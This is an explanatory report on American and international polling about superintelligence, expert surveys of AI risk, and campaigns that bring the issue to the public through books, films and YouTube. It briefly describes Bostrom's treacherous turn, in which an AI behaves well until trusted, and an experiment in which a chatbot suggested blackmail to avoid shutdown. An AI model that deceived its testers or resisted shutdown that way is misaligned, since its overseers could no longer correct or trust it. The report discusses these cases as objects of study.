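# Public attention to superintelligence and expert consensus among AI researchers

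## What do public attention and expert consensus mean when the subject is superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all major respects. Nobody has built it, though the leading AI companies are working towards it. People who fear the result want the public to take the prospect seriously and AI researchers to reach a shared judgment on how dangerous it is. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, combined these aims in a statement. The statement, set out in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It sets no threshold for either condition,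 and both are hard to define precisely.

### The terms

The definition above comes from Seth Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), a paper mostly about how to prevent and correct false claims on the subject. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a similar definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions require breadth, so a program that beats every mathematician at proving theorems but cannot plan a military campaign or run a company does not qualify.

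Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding than superintelligence and means AI that matches capable humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Some writers use an even weaker definition. Baum, for example, requires only that the system can reason across a wide range of domains, and does not specify how well.

Surveys of experts have used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to mean different things. Müller and Bostrom introduced it because they expected familiar labels such as AGI to put off some respondents. They defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts, a research group that runs large surveys of AI researchers, sets a much higher bar, using the term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that only matched the average worker in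 most professions would meet just the first definition. So if one survey yields an earlier date for HLMI than another, its respondents may have been forecasting a less capable machine.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. The second part of this definition matters when comparing figures, because existential risk includes a world in which everyone survives under the permanent rule of machines, while extinction risk does not.

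The word superintelligence became ambiguous in the United States in September 2026, when President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it had written "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows its definition from existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That definition includes spam filters, whereas the technology industry still mostly uses the single word for a hypothetical system beyond human ability. An American who hears the word from a pollster could now have either meaning in mind.

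### The argument for danger, and the doubts

The case for catastrophe starts from the idea that AI at roughly human level could take over the work of improving AI. Each version would then be better at designing the next, and ability might climb far past the human level in what Müller and Bostrom call an "intelligence explosion". The resulting system would pursue whatever goals it had ended up with, and it might harm people without any hostility, just because they were in the way. Safety tests might not reveal the problem, since a clever enough system could behave well until its testers trusted it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. If the system could by then outwit everyone who tried to stop it, people would have no chance to correct their mistake.

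Skeptics, whose objections Baum collected in 2018, dispute different steps of the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. The philosopher John Searle argued that computers cannot be conscious, and so cannot in the relevant sense be intelligent or want to destroy us. The usual reply is that a machine's effects on the world matter whether or not it is conscious. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, expects that developers could test a system while it was still too weak to fool them, and so detect a dangerous one early. The computer scientist Peter Bentley worries more about the alarm over AI than about AI itself. He predicts that big claims will attract money and regulation, the technology will disappoint, and research will collapse into another "AI winter". The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that anyone was trying to build AGI at all. Pinker's objection was wrong even then, since Baum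 cites a count of 45 AGI projects, and it is untenable now that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, publicly warns that superintelligence is coming soon, as Giella reports. Bentley's prediction of disappointment looks weaker after years of rapid progress. Goertzel's objection depends on how early in its development a system learns to deceive, which fast progress alone does not settle.

### Awareness, concern, salience and support

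A person can pay attention to superintelligence in several ways, and pollsters use different questions to measure them.

Awareness means having heard of an issue and being able to say roughly what it is. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 96% of US adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. These figures are about AI in general, and they measure only whether people have heard of it. Someone who has heard a lot about AI may still be unable to explain it.

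Concern is the worry people express when asked. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on September 30, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all, though nearly all of them must have heard of AI, given Pew's figure.

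Salience is how high an issue ranks among everything a person cares about. It can be low even when concern is high. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), which Pew Research Center published just over a week after the Quinnipiac poll, found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections. That put AI eleventh of sixteen issues, just below gun policy and far below the economy, at 84%. The two polls are not strictly comparable, as one sampled adults and the other registered voters. But the 44% probably overstates the salience of superintelligence, because Pew asked about AI as a whole and the figure includes people who are worried about their jobs or a nearby data center.

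Support for a policy also differs from concern, as the Quinnipiac figures show. 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. That is 13 points more than the share concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of adults want the standards without having that worry. Only 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, so at least 43% of adults are concerned about human survival but did not choose a halt. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found a similar gap that month, with Americans wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

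A campaign can therefore succeed on one of these measures without changing the others. For example, an advertisement that raises concern from 73% to 80% may not change how anyone votes.

### Spread of opinion, consensus and perceived consensus

The simplest measure of expert consensus is how far apart experts' answers lie. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". People who had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford gave the worst outcome 24% on average, while members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence gave it 6%. Individuals within each group also differed.

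Expert consensus is agreement among the great majority of qualified researchers on a stated claim, reached by weighing evidence. Whether a consensus exists depends on which claim is stated. Researchers whose estimates of catastrophe run from 1% to 60% could all agree that the risk is above zero, or that it deserves more study. Similar estimates can also occur without consensus. If forty researchers all say 10% because each remembers the figure from the same well-known book, they have no consensus, because none of them weighed the evidence.

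Perceived consensus is what people outside a field believe about how far its experts agree. The best-known example is global warming. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree on the basics, but many people don't realize this. Much of the misinformation on the subject is meant to persuade people that scientists disagree, and Baum cites several studies in which members of the public who reject the science also tend to think scientists are divided. Baum thought in 2018 that nobody needed to spread such falsehoods about superintelligence because there was "rather little consensus" to hide. People can also overestimate how far experts agree. A reader who sees a long list of eminent signatures under a warning may conclude that the whole field shares that view, when the list includes only those who agreed to sign.

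### Why anyone wants to influence them

For the public to influence the law, voters have to be worried, the worry has to rank high enough to affect how they vote, they need some policy to ask for, and politicians have to believe that they mean it. On the figures above, salience, or how high the worry ranks, seems to be the condition furthest from being met. Baum adds that the public can also have commercial influence, since its members buy the products of the companies that do the research.

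Researchers can affect the outcome more directly because some of them build the systems. A team that wrongly believes its tests would expose a deceptive AI will misjudge the danger of its own work. Researchers can also refuse to take part or put pressure on their employers. Baum cites as a precedent the Google staff who successfully opposed the company's role in Project Maven, a military AI project. Researchers influence officials through advice, since regulators and public funders mostly cannot assess the technical claims themselves. When the experts disagree, an official can usually find one who supports what the official already wanted to do.

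It is uncertain which of these routes matters most. Baum listed the relevant groups in approximate order of importance, with developers first and the lay public last. He wrote that the public's significance for superintelligence was "not well established at this time" because private companies did most of the work. They still do, but the politics has changed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the renaming of AI as an attempt to improve increasingly negative public perceptions of it. If that is right, the White House at least thinks public opinion matters. This is weak evidence against Baum's doubt, because Sanders's bill is only a proposal and renaming AI does not change what developers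 build.

### A short history

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument that superintelligence could be dangerous to a wide readership. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it.

Two more letters followed in 2023. In March, the same institute asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement.

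The call for a prohibition came on October 22, 2025, and the Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the call was for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in September 2026. Current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for slower development. In a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults, taken from September 13 to 15, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

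### Median, mean and response rate

Surveys of experts usually reach the public as a single number, and the choice of number can change the message. Suppose nine researchers estimate the probability that superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and their answers, in percent, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 60 and 90. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of answers, is 180 / 9 = 20%, higher than seven of the nine answers. "The typical researcher says 5%" and "researchers say 20% on average" are both accurate, but neither shows that two of the nine think catastrophe is more likely than not.

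The same thing happens with dates. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers made the mean decades later. Another 4% of respondents ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left them out of both figures. They had little choice with the mean, because "never" can't be averaged with a year.

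The response rate is the share of the people invited who answer. If the nine researchers were the only ones to reply out of thirty, the response rate would be 30%. If the other twenty-one had ignored the survey because they found the question silly and would have said 1%, the mean for all thirty would be 6.7% and the median 1%. This is non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. A low response rate does not prove that this bias exists. If the other twenty-one held the same mix of views as the nine, the original figures would be correct for all thirty.

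Müller and Bostrom received replies from 31% of the people they approached. The response rate ranged from 65% among the AGI conference-goers, who had attended events that the two men organized or hosted, to 10% in the Greek association. Pessimism was also highest in the AGI group and lowest in the Greek association. The average probability of existential catastrophe across all respondents was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, would lower it to about 12%, and even that assumes that the 26 Greek researchers who replied think like the 224 or so who did not.

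## What does the public think about superintelligence, and how firmly?

Most pollsters ask about "AI" without mentioning superintelligence, so respondents may be thinking of anything from chatbots to killer robots. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, avoided this problem in two American surveys by telling respondents what superintelligence means.

### When pollsters define superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the earlier survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with its 2025 call for a prohibition. The survey asked 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5 about "Superhuman AI", which it described as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Of these respondents, 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, including 30% who said nobody should ever develop it and about 34%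 who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% were content for companies to develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible, and 16% fell somewhere in between. Opposition was slightly lower for AI that only matches skilled human experts, with 56% against and 17% in favor.

Respondents formed these opinions after a briefing. It described what such a system could do and said that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. It also said that proponents promise "enormous benefits" while critics warn of "extreme risks". This covers both sides, but a person new to the subject would have had little else to base an opinion on. Of the respondents, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good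 reason to build it, so at least 33% must have agreed with both.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, summed up the survey more boldly, telling the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute reported that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and the 95% seems to be everyone else, including people with no clear view. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 16% who would let companies carry on.

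Bryson Gillette conducted its other survey, of 1,000 registered voters, at the end of September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. The firm changed both the question and the population it sampled, so the drop from 64% to 58% doesn't show that opposition softened.

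### How many people fear for human survival?

Politico's mid-September 2026 poll, conducted by the research firm Public First, covered six countries. According to The Blaze, 17% of US respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The total was 61% among Donald Trump's 2024 voters and 72% among Kamala Harris's.

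Americans' views were similar to those in the other countries polled. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same poll, puts the share who saw at least a moderate risk between 55% and 65% in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Between 22% and 33% in each country saw very little risk or none. Americans chose the most extreme answer, "almost certainly", more often than the rest; the six-country average was 12%. Public First questioned more than 2,000 people per country, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

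Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 US adults about concern instead of risk. The poll ran from September 24 to 27 and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. Of those adults, 73% were concerned about human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned.

A third wording gives a much lower number. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

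The 27%, 63% and 73% come from differently worded questions, so they don't show that fear rose over the summer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully call it unlikely, call it a moderate risk, and say they are very concerned about it. "Concerned" is especially loose, since people can worry about an outcome because it is terrible or because it is probable. The 27% is probably the best guide to how many Americans expected extinction, at least before September.

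Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, read the Politico results as a classic technology panic. In this view, people have heard frightening stories about AI but haven't yet felt its benefits, and their fear will fade as they use it. Chilson's evidence, reported by the Romanian news channel Digi24, is that in every country except Spain a third or more of respondents had rarely or never used AI. The Future of Life Institute's survey partly supports this view, since daily users of AI were among the groups most likely to back unrestricted development, at 39%. But people who did well on that survey's quiz about what AI can already do were more worried. Among high scorers, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. So using AI more may well make people more comfortable with it, but it is far from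 clear that knowing more about it would.

### Why one poll found 48% for a pause and another 68%

In Politico's poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. Earlier the same month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked voters about the bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it.

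| | Politico and Public First | Data for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,064 US adults | More than 1,300 likely voters |
| What people had to judge | AI is good enough now, so pause to reduce the risks; or keep developing it for significant further benefits | A proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently |
| Form of answer | Choose between two positions, or don't know | Support or oppose |
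| Result | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | 68% support, 25% oppose |

With samples of this size, chance could account for a gap of three or four points, but hardly for twenty.

The difference between adults and likely voters probably explains little of the gap between the polls. In Politico's poll, 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause. The two groups were of similar size in 2024, so the figure for voters as a whole would be about 51%, only three points above the figure for all adults. Timing doesn't explain the gap either, because Data for Progress published its result before Politico's interviews. If alarm was growing that month, the Data for Progress figure should have been lower.

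More of the gap may come from people without a firm view. Politico recorded 22% as not knowing, while only about 7% in the Data for Progress poll neither supported nor opposed the bill. Excluding these people, support is 61% in the Politico poll and 73% in the Data for Progress poll, which cuts the gap from 20 points to 12.

The form of the question could explain much of what remains. Politico's respondents had to give up the further benefits of AI to choose a pause. People asked whether they support a proposal can say yes without giving up anything, and they sometimes say yes to conflicting proposals. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. More than a third must have supported both, though developers cannot do both at once.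 These respondents may have meant that either policy would be better than the current one, and some supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill may have meant the same.

The proposals also differed in content. The bill would pause advanced AI only until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, while Politico's pause had no stated end. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, so voters who cared about the ban but were lukewarm about the pause had to accept or reject both together. Republicans seem to have been the most sensitive to these differences. Their support for the bill was 63%, 19 points higher than the share of Trump voters who chose Politico's pause. The corresponding gap for Democrats and Harris voters was 14 points.

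Including an argument in the question may matter less than one would expect. In 2023 YouGov, a polling company, asked three random groups about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% in the group given no arguments, 61% in the group given the case in favor, and 60% in the group given both sides. But YouGov did not vary the answer options, which are where the two polls of September 2026 differ most. To find out how much each difference matters, a pollster would have to ask each question to a random half of the same sample.

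Other polls suggest that people's answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. Quinnipiac University gave people four options, and 47% chose to slow development while 30% chose to halt it. Many of Politico's 48% would presumably have chosen a slowdown if offered one. The CBS News poll of 2,051 adults, conducted September 16 to 18, also found a preference for slowing over stopping. People choose caution by a wide margin when the alternative is speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The polling center AP-NORC titled an October 2026 release of its results *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

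The preference for slower development is therefore solid, since it appears under every wording. Support for a complete halt is much less solid, ranging from 30% to 68% of Americans depending on how pollsters ask.

### Trust in AI companies and their staff

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% didn't have much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey ranked technology companies fourth among the bodies that should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Low scorers on the quiz, however, ranked the companies first.

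People distrust the laboratories' leaders but tend to think that employees who warn about AI are sincere. Politico asked whether laboratory employees who say that AI will kill us all believe it or are promoting their products. Digi24 reports that people in all six countries leaned towards thinking the employees believe it. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to call the warnings marketing.

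### Did opinion change in September 2026?

The high figures in the September polls, Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73%, followed a burst of public warnings from AI company staff. No earlier poll used the same wording as either question, so we can't tell from these figures whether opinion changed after the warnings.

One poll question allows a comparison across the month. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives, and 55% said more harm. At the end of September, the figure was 53%. With these sample sizes, a two-point difference is too small to distinguish from sampling error, so the polls show no detectable change. The share had risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over that earlier period, the share who expected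 AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

YouGov has the best series of polls on concern about extinction, which is a different worry from everyday harm. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 US adults it surveyed were very or somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the ..." (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

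YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from September 2026 with those from 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals was measured over three years, so it is only an inference that much of it happened in September. A similar question from March 2026 provides limited evidence about the timing. YouGov asked then about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned. If answers about AI would have been similar, a good part of the liberal rise came after March. That assumption is very uncertain, since the question was broader and not all Democrats are liberals.

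YouGov did report broader signs of rising concern that month. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey from September 18 to 21. After a week of warnings in the news, YouGov described a similar trend in Britain in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

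General unease about AI had been steady for three years before September's warnings. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share saying so jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, then stayed at 50% or higher in every reading through June 2026, when it was again 52%.

The political divide looks new. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and psychology, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. Less than a year later, YouGov found that liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. The two studies used different measures, but in YouGov's own 2023 figures, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry.

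### Where extinction ranks among worries

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the finding in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The finding is more believable because it runs against the group's aim of getting people to worry about existential risk.

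How low a concern ranks depends partly on what else is on the list. Clearer Thinking asked about 16 concerns, and the suffering of AI systems came last by a clear margin. But extinction also ranks below more familiar harms in other polls. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% for misinformation, 83% for personal privacy and 79% for children's development. Even in late September, when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

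In The Argument's poll, few of the voters who thought extinction from AI was likely made AI a political priority. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their two most important issues, while about 2% thought it likely and included AI. Only 6% of all voters put AI in their top two, so most of that group must have had something else about AI in mind. Pew found that 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Pew let people call any number of issues important.

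Some people who say they expect extinction but care more about grocery prices may be answering casually, without believing it the way they believe their rent is due. Others may believe it but see no way that voting could help. The polls don't distinguish between these groups. This matters to campaigners because a plausible policy might win over the second group but would do little to persuade the first.

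### AI in the November elections

Many voters were unhappy about AI before the congressional elections of November 2026. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March (The Washington Times, 2026), 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But voters in the NBC poll trusted neither party to handle the issue, which gives those who want regulation little reason to switch parties.

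The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), judged that AI had become a prominent issue for the first time. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. These are present-day grievances that a voter can have without thinking about superintelligence. Data centers in particular had made AI a local issue. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community.

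Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That fits the low priority voters gave AI in the polls. Transformer also noted that pro-AI-safety campaign groups did well and AI industry groups did poorly. This is weaker evidence about voters than it looks, because Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and a group that had mostly backed Democrats would have done well whatever voters thought about AI. Politicians may still react to these results. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

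## How have people tried to make the public pay attention, and what did each method reach?

For about a decade, campaigners on superintelligence paid little attention to the public. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that this spending created a supply of people who found work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The donors presumably thought a few hundred well-placed people would matter more than millions of worried voters.

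Some of the same groups now want a mass audience. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, decided that researchers had done plenty of work on how AI could escape human control but too few people could explain it. Noah Wilson, who has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum for mass outreach, thinks safety research will not catch up with AI development unless public pressure slows that development.

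A campaign can reach people, persuade them, or change a decision. Most of the published figures are about reach, which is by far the easiest of the three to measure because websites count views automatically.

### Books and scenarios

A popular book can present the whole argument, and interviews about it reach people who never read it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and makes videos about AI, they had spent decades on research before concluding that it would be too little, too late. The book became a New York Times bestseller. Its endorsers include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official for arms control. The sales and endorsements are signs of reach and of some success with elites, but they are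 weak evidence that the book persuaded ordinary readers, because anyone who buys a book with that title is probably half convinced already.

Scenario writers tell a story instead of making an argument. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how an AI company automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. Concrete events are easier to picture and retell than a chain of abstract premises. But the dates and turning points depend heavily on the writers' judgment, which readers absorbed in the story may forget.

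Both works reached much of their audience through video. 80,000 Hours turned *AI 2027* into a film-like YouTube video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which has passed 10 million views, though its makers had expected between 15,000 and 50,000. They later also adapted the book, after a five-hour interview with Soares. One viewer of the second video thought it was too technical for a general audience and asked whether anyone had tested it with such an audience.

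### Film

One famous precedent for campaigners who put their hopes in film is *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war that drew about 100 million American viewers one night in November 1983. President Reagan had watched it privately in October and written in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. If the film influenced him, it did so directly and not through public opinion, since the public hadn't yet seen it.

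There is better evidence for the effect of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about global warming. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen compared purchases of voluntary carbon offsets near cinemas that showed the film with purchases elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases near those cinemas rose by 50% relative to the rest, though the effect may not have lasted. The film seems to have changed what some people did, but few people bought offsets to begin with, so even a 50% rise involved a small part of the audience.

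The figures for AI films measure viewing. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the possible threat from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million YouTube views when The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote about it, but many people who watch a trailer never see the film. Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short about superintelligence, has had about 507,000 views online. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent about 4.6 million minutes on the film. If it cost roughly as much to make as the $20,000 prize it won, each dollar bought about 228 minutes of viewing.

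### Paid and independent video creators

Campaign groups pay video creators because the creators already have an audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence, got a total of just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

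Other groups fund creators directly. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their work in that time to be about AI's effects on society. They did not all have to talk about extinction, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women, many of them in East Africa and the African diaspora, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from AI safety groups.

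Independent creators can do just as well. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from further down in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. This is a little worrying for anyone who wants the public to be accurately informed, because the more lurid title spread further.

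Sponsored creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose SciShow took ControlAI's sponsorship, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, though he took the opposite view seriously. That independence probably makes Green more credible to viewers, but it also means that the sponsored video's 1.8 million views can't all be counted as exposure to ControlAI's full case.

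View counts are also a poor guide to action. In May 2025 the creator of the small channel Siliconversations spent a whole video urging viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A much more polished collaboration between ControlAI and the channel Rational Animations got about 1.4 million views, but people who know both campaigns believe it led to far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only about one per 700 views. The smaller channel's viewers may have been keener to start with, but a clear and persistent request seems to matter a lot.

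### What a minute of attention costs

The best-known attempt to compare these videos is Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). GiveWell is an organization that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted something similar for AI safety. They started with YouTube because the data were easiest to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

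views × video length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × message weight

The audience weight is 1 for an average person anywhere in the world and higher for viewers with more influence or useful skills. Fidelity measures how well the video conveys an important message, and the message weight runs from −1 to 1 according to how much the evaluator likes that message. Dividing the total by the cost of the videos, including the creator's time, gives minutes per dollar. Good channels scored 150 to 300.

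Abramovitch and Chen compared this with three alternatives. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes of viewing per dollar. YouTube advertising costs about 3 cents for a 15-second view, which is about 8 minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement would reach 120 million people for $8 million, which is also about 8 minutes per dollar.

The gap between the channels and the advertisements is smaller than it looks, because the channels' figures are weighted for quality and most of the advertisements' figures are not. Mox, which was pitching a fellowship for creators, gives an unweighted figure of about 120 minutes per dollar for AI safety videos. That is still about fifteen times the figure for advertising, and people who chose a video are surely paying more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end.

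How reliable are the figures for individual channels? Robert Miles, who has made videos on AI safety for about ten years, is a good test. Abramovitch estimated that viewers had spent 31.6 million minutes on Miles's channel, at a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years:

31.6 million minutes / $1 million ≈ 32 minutes per dollar

Multiplied by a quality weight of 12, this is about 380. Miles then replied with his own data. Viewers had spent 46 million minutes on the channel and another 97 million on videos he had made for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, and he had received only about $300,000 in grants:

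143.7 million minutes / $300,000 ≈ 479 minutes per dollar

This is fifteen times the first estimate, before any weighting. Neither figure is clearly right. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles gave up by making videos, and counting that as a cost gives an estimate of 144. The larger totals also leave out whatever Computerphile spent. Michaël Trazzi, who posts short clips on TikTok, found a similar error in the estimate for his account. It rose from 18 to 160 minutes per dollar after he supplied the correct viewing time.

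The quality weights are even less certain. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a total weight of 0.2, while Trazzi gave it 2.7, about thirteen times as much. Creators have an obvious interest in scoring their own work highly, but an outsider has no objective way to settle the disagreement. Abramovitch and Chen acknowledged this and invited readers to enter their own numbers.

A third problem is that the formula treats every minute as equally valuable. A two-minute introduction watched by 100 million people yields 200 million minutes, while an hour-long discussion watched by 4 million yields 240 million, so the discussion scores higher. One critic would prefer the introduction, arguing that the most important points come early. Abramovitch replied that nobody takes action because of a one-minute video, and that he would value 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour more than 100 million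 watching for two minutes. The choice of measure greatly affects the rankings. When a commenter counted views per dollar instead of minutes, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, six times as many as the runner-up.

The viewing time each dollar buys also depends on luck, which averages hide. By the end of 2025 people had watched 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027* video for 1.4 million hours. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, so each dollar bought about 525 minutes. The same team's next video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and bought about 145 minutes per dollar. If the first video had got 50,000 views, the most its makers expected, each dollar would have bought only 3 minutes, which is worse than advertising. A funder who looks only at channels that have already succeeded will overestimate how much viewing time another dollar would buy.

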